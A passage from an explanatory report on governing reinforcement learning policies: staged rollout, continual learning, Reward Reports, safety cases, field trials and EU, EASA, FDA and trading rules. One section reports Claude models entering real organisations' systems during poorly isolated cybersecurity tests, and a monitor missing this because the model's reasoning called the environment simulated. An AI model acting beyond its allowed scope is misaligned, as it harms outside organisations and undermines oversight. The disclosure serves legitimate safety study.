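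Rollback can fail too. An old version of the policy may not work with a new sensor, and if the building has changed since engineers last used that version, it may be less safe than the one it replaces. The team should therefore test rollback before anyone needs it.

### Releasing a policy in stages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, describes a typical sequence for putting a policy into use:

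1. Test it on recorded scenarios that the team kept out of training.
2. Stress-test it in a simulator.
3. Replay real events in a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the particular system.
4. Run it in shadow mode. The policy receives live data and logs what it would do, while the old controller stays in charge.
5. Give it control of a small part of the real system, known as a canary release.
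6. Extend it to the whole system, but only after testing the monitoring and the rollback.

Shadow mode is safe, and engineers can use it to find where the two controllers disagree and examine those cases. Like any recorded data, it doesn't include the results of actions that nobody took.

A canary release does produce real outcomes, but often too few to reveal a rare failure.

A system's design affects how easily people can check and reverse a change. *EXHOLD* (2026) describes a system at the ride-hailing company DiDi that decides how long to hold a possible match. A learned policy sorts each match into a tier, and a separate table gives the holding time for each tier. Engineers can recalculate the table from recent logs, or make it more cautious, without retraining the policy. Anyone checking a decision can look up the tier and the time.

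### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A frozen policy stays the same until people replace it, so the policy in use is the one they tested, but its performance can decline as conditions change. A policy that keeps learning can adapt to those changes, but it may start to behave in ways that nobody has tested.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed policy should keep learning if it still receives a reliable reward and the problem is too complex to solve during training. They give four reasons why conditions change after release: the policy's actions alter its surroundings, outside events do too, people change their goals, and situations arise that were missing from training. A ride-matching policy, for example, affects its own future choices because each match moves a driver to another part of the city.

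Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has used a matching policy that continues to learn while in use. Lyft reported more than $30 million in additional revenue a year and shorter pickup times. Before releasing the policy globally, it ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in live use and compare the results.

Cursor updates the model behind its code suggestions every 1.5 to 2 hours, using feedback from a service that handles over 400 million requests a day. The trained model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures don't separate the benefit of frequent updates from the benefit of training on user feedback. Each model is fixed until the next one replaces it, so this is closer to fast versioning than to a policy that changes with every step.

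The main objection to continual learning is that people can test a frozen policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen policies either become unsafe as conditions change or need human intervention, which has its own risks. Their reply shows that a frozen policy needs maintenance, but not that continual learning is safer, because a team can instead retrain the policy, test the new version and release it only if it passes.

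They also recommend online monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Their advice to treat saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts" is harder to accept, because an organisation can't return to an earlier version it didn't save. Saving regular snapshots would solve this without stopping the learning.

Approval is harder because Cursor's pace of 12 to 16 new versions a day is too fast for a committee to examine each one. People can instead approve the automatic tests and limits that every version has to meet. A statistical test such as Dejavu can control the risk over a series of updates, but it may need too much data for updates this frequent.

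Oralytics, a clinical trial in dental health, is a more cautious example. Its policy kept learning while it chose when to send prompts to participants' phones. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), the researchers kept the policy's action probabilities within a range they had set in advance. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes two fallbacks. If a phone couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one. If the system couldn't build a schedule properly, it chose each action with probability 0.5, without using the learned policy.

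A random choice would be an unsafe fallback for a robot near stairs, but it suits a trial in which either action is acceptable and researchers need to compare them later. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that without dedicated monitoring, failures in digital health systems that use online AI can spread quickly and silently. A fallback can make these failures even harder to notice, because participants still receive prompts.

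### Reward Reports

A team that changes a policy needs to know why its predecessors chose the current reward. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document for this purpose with six parts:

- **System details:** who runs the system, when it is in use and whom to contact.
- **Optimisation intent:** the goal, the measures in the reward, other measures that people should watch, and known cases of reward hacking.
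- **Institutional interface:** who is affected, and how they can contest a decision.
- **Implementation:** how the team built the reward, measured its parts and collected the data.
- **Evaluation:** what the team tested, and how far the results apply to real use.
- **System maintenance:** when to revise the report, which events require an earlier revision, and a changelog.

A model card, the best-known document of this kind, describes a trained model, including its intended uses and test results. It omits why the designers chose the objective and what evidence would change their minds. Even a new card for each version would leave out how the system and its users affect one another over time. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference from model cards, because each entry records what changed, why, and what the team learned from the system in use.

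The delivery robot's first report might state that the reward counts deliveries and falls but not disturbance to staff, and that five complaints in a month will trigger a review. After the review, the changelog would record a new penalty for disturbance and the complaints that led to it. An engineer who later wants to remove the penalty to speed up deliveries could then see why it was added.

The main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta designed to improve through user feedback and released in August 2022. Gilbert and colleagues prepared the report with help from the chatbot's designers. The questions include how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its public use. Other examples cover MuZero (game playing), MovieLens (film recommendation) and Project Flow (traffic control).

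Adoption of Reward Reports appears limited. The project page names no outside organisation that uses the format, and the team says there that many questions remain about how it applies to different systems. Companies may use similar documents without publishing them. The worked examples show that people can complete the template, but not that doing so prevents harm.

### A safety argument for a learned vehicle

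A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt an existing method for building one, called AMLAS, to reinforcement learning. They demonstrate the result, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has six stages:

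1. **Safety scoping.** The team sets the requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions. It must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these into requirements for the learned component. Nothing changes here, because the policy controls the whole vehicle.
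3. **Data management.** A reinforcement learner generates its own data, so the team writes plans for training, internal tests and verification instead of collecting a dataset. A separate group writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.
4. **Model learning.** The developers reward progress towards the goal and subtract 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. In 1,000 random tests, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2% of the time, spent 15.9 steps in unsafe zones on average and hit the obstacle 7.56% of the time.
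5. **Model verification.** The separate group runs 500 random tests, with similar results, and 250 tests that start near the obstacle. In the second set, success drops to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rises to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle fails two requirements.
6. **Model deployment.** The team would test the vehicle as part of the whole delivery system and log its errors. Imrie and colleagues only describe this stage, because the vehicle failed the previous one.

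The independent verification found a weakness that the random tests had missed. Even without that weakness, the safety argument would have left several things unproved.

The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test results include only averages. If 80% of missions spent 5 steps there and the rest spent 60, the average would be 16, even though one mission in five would break the limit.

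The success rate is also too close to its threshold. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would have nearly a one-in-four chance of scoring 60.2% or more in 1,000 tests. To make a pass convincing, the team could have required the lower end of a confidence interval to be above 60%.

All the evidence comes from a simulator that Imrie and colleagues assume represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They also check the requirements with a mathematical model of the policy's behaviour, but they estimate that model's probabilities from 5,000 runs in the same simulator, so any errors in the simulator would affect this check too.

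Finally, the published formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As written, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle on at least 60% of missions. The reported results are sensible, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the calculation. It still shows why someone should check that a formal requirement means what the team intended.

### Learned control of commercial cooling

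*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a more complete example of controls in use. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran live trials of a learned controller on two cooling plants, one at a university and the other at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the energy used.

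Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, all within 59 limits on its actions. It then discarded any that seemed likely to break one of 24 limits on later sensor readings, with an extra margin where its ten neural networks' predictions differed. It usually chose the remaining option with the best energy forecast, but on 5% of steps it tried a promising option with a less certain forecast.

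The learned controller and Trane's ordinary one alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane's controller was a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned it before the trials.

The ordinary controller was also the fallback. The learned one could take over only after the building's operator flipped a switch. It lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or couldn't find an allowed action. Staff on either side could also turn it off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, without having to prove that anything was wrong. Only Trane could then turn it back on.

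The team retrained the model every day, so it needed a way to judge new versions. Early versions predicted energy use well but didn't account for the effect of the actions they chose, because the ordinary controller had rarely varied its settings. To detect this, engineers listed a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce. For example, running too many chillers when demand is low wastes energy. A model's average error on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it.

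Writing the limits was difficult because the building managers had never had to state them so exactly. Some limits conflicted, which left the controller with no allowed action. Others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too, and the engineers relaxed them with Trane's help. The learned controller met the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the ordinary one.

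In one case, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The 45°F limit applied to the main sensor, so the learned controller set the chiller to 47°F and stayed within the limit. This saved energy and was harmless if the main sensor was right. But if the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was too warm, and monitoring based on that sensor would not have revealed it.

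*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trials as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The trials took place in a mild season, and Luo and colleagues did not have enough time to test which of their safeguards mattered.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer test at a commercial data centre in China. The policy, trained on old records, controlled the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units. In one server room, the operator first let it control 4 of the 11 units, then 6, then all of them, as in a canary release. Cooling energy per unit of server energy fell by 14% to 21%.

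Zhan and colleagues compared periods with similar server loads instead of assigning the controllers at random, so other differences could have affected the savings. They observed no safety violations in more than 2,000 hours. Even if the hours were independent, this would rule out only rates above about one violation in 670 hours, or 13 a year.

### A narrow role in food delivery

A designer can also limit the harm a policy can do by giving it very few choices. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes such a system at the delivery company DoorDash. An existing program assigns couriers to orders and balances speed against batching, in which one courier carries several orders. For each shop, the learned policy can only multiply the weight on speed by 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. Choosing 1 reproduces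 the program's original behaviour, and the program still rules out impossible assignments.

DoorDash also limited exploration. To collect training data, it tried random multipliers in only 0.5% of its regions at a time, over two periods of about two days. It then ran a two-week switchback experiment in about 4,000 regions, choosing the old or new system at random for each region every two hours.

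The gains were small but statistically significant. The share of batched orders rose by about 0.5 percentage points, and couriers spent 1.3 seconds less on an average delivery of about 19 minutes. Customers waited about one second longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is consistent with an average delay of up to about 2.7 seconds, so the experiment is good evidence against a large one.

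Averages can hide harm to particular shops or couriers. Wu and colleagues write that production use should include monitoring couriers' workload and regional differences, and setting criteria for rolling back the policy. They also warn that the policy's reliability depends heavily on the marketplace staying stable after release.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Tests need controls too, because a test can cause real harm if its environment isn't what people think it is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. In all four, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built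 all the tests.

The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products, as is standard in such tests. This made the isolation of the environment even more important, and Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Someone independent of the partner could have checked the isolation before each test by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

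The company's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 records and missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff found that group in August while preparing records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The group contained one incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded from further experiments that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. The company wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

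An automated monitor made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. This monitor, which read the models' reasoning after the event, missed the most serious case because that reasoning described the environment as simulated. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A simple alarm on any outside connection would not depend on the model's reasoning.

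In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes further changes, which include more monitoring, better-protected test environments and requirements for outside partners.

### When people catch errors

Any of these controls can become a formality. A team can fill in every part of a Reward Report without changing the reward, and someone who has approved many good recommendations may stop reading new ones carefully.

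In the cases above, people caught errors when they had something to compare the policy with. Luo and colleagues found overly tight limits by regularly comparing the learned controller's decisions with those of the ordinary controller. They had also written down in advance how a good model should respond, which is how they found models that ignored their own actions. The verification team in the AMLAS-RL example tested a dangerous situation that the developers' random tests had rarely covered. Anthropic's staff found the missing tests while preparing evidence for outsiders.

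People did worse when they relied on the system's own account or on appearances. In its first explanation, Anthropic gave too much weight to its models' statements, and the person watching the simulated claw was fooled when it only hovered in front of a ball.

The time available also limits what people can do. The cooling controller acted every five minutes, so an operator could sometimes intervene before the next decision. DoorDash's policy makes hundreds of millions of decisions a day, too many for people to review one by one. They can instead choose the five allowed multipliers, watch the overall results and return to the old system.

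These cases don't show how often people miss errors. An organisation can estimate this for its own reviewers by planting known mistakes among the decisions they check. If the reviewers catch all 20 planted mistakes, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The planted mistakes need to resemble the ones that matter, because a reviewer who notices an impossible speed may still approve a simulator in which the probability of a fall is 1% instead of 5%.

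## What laws and regulators require

Organisations can adopt most of the controls described so far voluntarily, but laws require some of them. Regulators have also proposed rules that may still change, and they publish guidance that companies don't have to follow. Most of these texts apply to any AI system or machine that could hurt someone, and few mention reinforcement learning.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
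|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Adopted law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted law that applies from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by August 2028 |
| European aviation, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, with comments closed in March 2026 |
| European aviation, AI concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, not binding |
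| US medical devices, change control plans | Binding law since December 2022, with non-binding guidance on what a plan should contain |
| EU rules on automated trading | Binding since January 2018 |
| California's law on frontier AI developers | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier AI developers | Adopted laws that take effect at the start of 2027 |

### Which policies the EU AI Act covers

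Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A learned policy fits that description however it was trained. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a European counterpart of the X-62A.

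The most important duties here apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what they do, such as assigning work to people based on their behaviour or serving as a safety component in road traffic control. Lawyers often call these stand-alone systems. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product that an outside body must assess, such as a medical device.

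The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to systems in products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

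The same regulation narrowed the term "safety component". A system that only adds convenience or optimises performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned controller that saves energy in an office cooling plant would probably fall outside the definition. A delivery robot's policy also adds convenience, but a bad decision near stairs could drop the robot on someone, so it would probably still count.

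### What the Act requires of a high-risk policy

The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Article 9 requires a risk management process that lasts as long as the system is in use. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds or how much evidence is enough. If the threshold for falls is 2%, a robot that falls 4 times in 200 trips just meets it with its observed rate, but the upper 95% confidence bound is about 4.5%. A careful provider would state in advance which of the two figures has to meet the threshold.

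No article specifically addresses rewards, but an annex on technical documentation requires the provider to record "what the system is designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. This overlaps with part of a Reward Report, though the annex doesn't require a running record of how the reward has changed.

Article 10 requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which seems to include transitions from a simulator. If so, a provider whose simulator used a fall probability of 1% when the true figure was 5% could be violating Article 10.

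Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also know that people tend to trust machines too much. Nobody can approve each command of a robot that acts ten times a second, so in practice oversight means choosing where the robot may go, watching for warning signs and having a working stop button.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. For example, a robot might avoid the short corridor after one unlucky fall and so collect no more data there. Planned exploration could break the loop but could also cause falls, and the Act leaves the provider to balance the two.

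A provider must have the system assessed before release, and again after a "substantial modification". This term excludes changes that the provider planned in the original assessment. Article 43 confirms that the exclusion covers systems that keep learning, if the technical documentation describes the planned changes. A provider might specify, for example, that the policy will retrain every week, that its top speed will stay at 1.5 m/s and that its fall rate must pass a stated test. A clause such as "the policy will improve with experience" would be too vague for an assessor to check.

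Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review experience from the system's use after release, so that it can tell when the system needs correcting. The European Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but under the 2026 regulation it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This monitoring can detect drift on the routes the policy uses, but not a repair in a corridor the robot has stopped visiting. The Act doesn't require anyone to run an experiment to find such repairs.

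Exploration before release can also fall under the Act, because its exemption for research and testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. For stand-alone systems, Article 60 normally requires the informed consent of the people involved and limits a test to six months, which can be extended once by another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

### How the rules for machinery changed

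The AI Act sorts product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A laws. Almost none of those duties apply directly to products covered by Section B laws, which have to include similar requirements themselves. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlaps between the Act and machinery law. This affects most robots in factories and warehouses.

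The European Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, oversight, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

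*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection has moved rather than disappeared. That is fair for the manufacturer's duties, if the Commission writes the new requirements well. But the list of articles to carry over omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use a system, such as following its instructions and assigning oversight to trained people. A warehouse that ignores a rule against running its robots on wet floors may therefore no longer be breaking the AI Act.

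The Machinery Regulation already has rules for machines whose behaviour evolves. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could result from how the machine is meant to evolve. These rules suit learned policies well because an engineer can use a shield to keep the machine within its movement space without knowing what the policy will learn.

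The regulation also requires an outside assessment when machine learning performs a safety function. If a robot's learned policy only chooses routes, and a conventional brake controller keeps the robot away from stairs, the manufacturer can probably avoid that assessment and therefore the high-risk category. This gives companies a legal reason to keep safety functions separate from the learned policy, but the two are separate only if the brake controller can stop the robot whatever the policy does.

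### Aviation: a proposal without reinforcement learning and a draft with it

Civil aviation is also in Section B, so the AI Act reaches aircraft through aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing the detailed rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
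- Level 1 assists a person, who makes the decisions.
- Level 2 can decide and act under human oversight.
- Level 3 can operate with little or no human intervention at the time.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, but only up to Level 2. EASA says they respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* adds that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. A company that trained a flight controller by trial and error in a simulator would therefore have no standard to meet, even if the proposal became law unchanged.

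In September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 AI, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The paper has no legal force. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, quotes it as offering "actionable objectives" but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

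EASA assumes that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, so an applicant declares the conditions the system can handle, known as its operational domain, and provides evidence that it works throughout them. In ordinary aviation software, engineers must be able to trace each line of code to a requirement. For a learned system, the declared domain replaces some of that traceability.

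The applicant has to show that the training data or scenarios are correct, complete and representative. For a policy trained in a simulator, this requirement applies to the transition model. If an aircraft will fly in gusts of up to 15 m/s, a simulator that only models gusts up to 10 m/s is incomplete, and one that gets the aircraft's response to a gust wrong is incorrect. The applicant also has to show that the system generalises to situations outside its training.

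Good scenarios don't correct a bad reward. A controller rewarded only for saving fuel might learn to fly too close to a storm, even in a perfectly accurate simulator. EASA's framework requires every applicant to assess safety, security and ethics at the start, whatever the application. That assessment is an obvious place to check for anything the reward leaves out.

The draft allows for "shadow operations", in which a system gathers data in real service without the aircraft having to try uncertain actions. But as with any shadow mode, the records don't include the results of those actions.

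Earlier issues of the concept paper covered only models that stay frozen after approval, which excluded policies that keep learning in service. EASA's September paper lists configuration control and performance monitoring among the elements of AI assurance, and it suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect drift, incidents and unexpected behaviour. These controls suit a policy that engineers retrain and release in numbered versions, but they would be difficult to apply to one that changes on every flight.

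Two ideas for Level 3 resemble the runtime monitors described earlier. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, while under delegated oversight an independent system monitors it. Either would fail if it relied on the same faulty sensor as the policy. Unless a failure would be catastrophic, an applicant can qualify for a slightly lower assurance level by showing that the AI makes flying safer overall.

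### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices that carry more than a low risk, including software. A program like the AI Clinician would probably count as a device. The law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but only if doctors can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, which is hard in an emergency.

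A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That would make frequent retraining impractical. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

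1. A description of the planned changes, including whether they happen automatically and whether every hospital gets the same version.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass, and how users will hear about it.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

For a sepsis policy, the description might allow retraining on new records from adult patients but keep the 25 possible doses and the reward fixed. The protocol would set aside test records that developers can't use for training and keep the old version in place if the new one fails.

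A treatment policy is harder to test than a program that looks for tumours in scans, because the program's results can be compared with confirmed diagnoses, while nobody knows how a patient would have done on a different dose. Off-policy evaluation gives an estimate, but hidden confounding or a few heavily weighted patients can make a worse policy look better. A plan that says only "estimated survival must not fall" would therefore give weak protection.

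A manufacturer could limit this problem by allowing only small changes, but small changes add up over a course of treatment. Suppose a new version may differ from the approved one in at most 5% of decisions. Sepsis patients in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 decisions each, so if the differences were independent and reached the 5% limit, about 51% of patients would get at least one different recommendation.

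Monitoring after the update is also slow. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 22.5% to 25%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 3,600 patients on each version. A useful plan would therefore also track signs that appear sooner, such as very low blood pressure or unusually high doses, and require a prospective trial before any large change.

### One update under both sets of rules

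Suppose a company starts selling a learned policy for treating sepsis in Europe and the United States in 2029, when the AI Act's duties for products apply. The company plans to retrain the policy every three months. After a year, doctors notice more kidney injuries, and the company wants to add a penalty for them to the reward. It also considers extending the policy to children.

| Change | EU AI Act | FDA |
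|---|---|---|
| Retraining as described in the plan | No new assessment | No new submission if the new version passes the planned tests |
| Penalty for kidney injury, not in the plan | New assessment if the change affects compliance or the intended purpose | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Extension to children | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes | New submission, because the plan must keep the device within its intended use |

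The two systems have similar results but work differently. In the United States, the FDA reviews the plan. In Europe, the reviewer is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The FDA's guidance describes the contents of a plan in detail, while the AI Act covers planned changes in a few lines. European medical device law also has its own requirements for changes, so a change that satisfies the AI Act can still need the notified body's approval.

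The AI Act is more explicit than the FDA's guidance about learning from the policy's own results. Suppose doctors chose the policy's preferred dose half the time before its release and 90% of the time afterward. Other doses then fall from 50% to 10% of new records, so each retraining has less evidence that could show the preferred dose is wrong. If the system counts as one that continues to learn, the company has to address this feedback loop even if it planned the retraining. The FDA's guidance covers data and retraining in general, so a reviewer could raise the same problem, but the company might not think of it unprompted.

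The outcome in Europe also depends on when the company started selling the policy. A policy first sold in 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Adding the kidney penalty might end that exemption, which would give the company a reason to delay a change that protects patients. It is also unclear whether planned retraining would count as a significant change, because a policy sold before the duties applied never had an AI Act assessment that could have included the plan.

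These rules may change again. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as has now happened with machinery.

### Automated trading

The European financial rules that took effect in January 2018 apply to any trading algorithm, including one that uses a learned policy. A firm must test the algorithm away from live markets, and a designated person must authorise its release and any substantial update. Its first live use must stay within set limits, such as a maximum number of orders, much like a canary release.

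While the algorithm runs, automatic checks must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. If a firm allows a deviation of 5% and the last price was 100, the check blocks an order to buy at 112 before it reaches the exchange. These checks are effectively a shield. The firm also needs a "kill" function that cancels all its outstanding orders at once.

Alerts must appear within five seconds, but a program that sends 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 in that time. The automatic limits therefore matter more than human monitoring.

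A failure at the American firm Knight Capital in August 2012 shows why such controls are needed. The firm installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent more than 4 million unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Its program wasn't a learned policy, but a proper release procedure or a working limit on total orders could have prevented most of the loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million for breaking an existing rule on such limits.

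Limits on price and size can't catch every failure. A policy rewarded only for profit might learn to mislead other traders by placing orders and then cancelling them. Each order could be small and close to the market price. European law forbids this manipulation however the policy learned it, but the firm needs separate monitoring to detect it.

### State laws on frontier developers

Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, and some of these models fall under new American state laws. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes any reinforcement learning done after the first stage of training. A model trained with fewer operations is exempt, however capable it is.

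Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the normal reporting period to 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, in the trade publication The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

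These laws apply to a few very large companies and concern catastrophic harm. They wouldn't stop a smaller developer from training a coding agent on faulty tests, and they don't cover the delivery robot.

### Does reinforcement learning need its own rules?

Aviation offers the clearest argument for specific rules. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications* argues that existing aviation rules give applicants no adequate way to show that a reinforcement learning system complies, so there is not yet a legal framework for using one safely. On this view, the lack of specific rules does more to keep good policies out of use than to protect passengers from bad ones.

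General rules can also miss what is unusual about reinforcement learning. A rule about representative data suits a fixed dataset better than a learner whose data change with its policy. Few general rules cover who chose the reward, how the simulator was checked, or how many risky actions the learner may try. Imrie and colleagues adapted an established safety method before applying it to reinforcement learning.

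The first argument for rules that apply regardless of training method is that a person at the bottom of the stairs is no safer if the robot learned by imitation rather than by trial and error. Rules tied to one method would also be easy to avoid. Many robot policies learn first from demonstrations and then by trial and error, so a company could move some training from the second stage to the first to escape the stricter rules. Method-specific rules also take time to write. EASA's concept paper did not cover reinforcement learning until its third issue, and the agency's proposed rules still leave it out.

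Trading rules can be precise while applying equally to strategies written by people and strategies learned by programs. In both cases, for example, a firm must be able to cancel its orders. But such limits work because a regulator can state the harm as a number that a computer can check, and no one can write a comparable limit for "the wrong treatment".

It therefore makes sense to impose the same legal duties whatever method a developer uses, and to set out in guidance the evidence each method calls for. The law can require any delivery robot to keep its risk of hurting people below a stated level, while guidance explains what a developer who used reinforcement learning should show about the reward, the simulator and exploration. Regulators can update guidance faster than law, and companies would gain nothing by relabelling their method.

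Under the EU's 2026 regulation, organisations that want to assess high-risk systems must specify which technologies they are applying to assess, and "AI systems that learn from their environment" have their own code. The duties are the same for every technology, but a body that has only checked image classifiers would have to apply separately to assess a robot that learns by acting.
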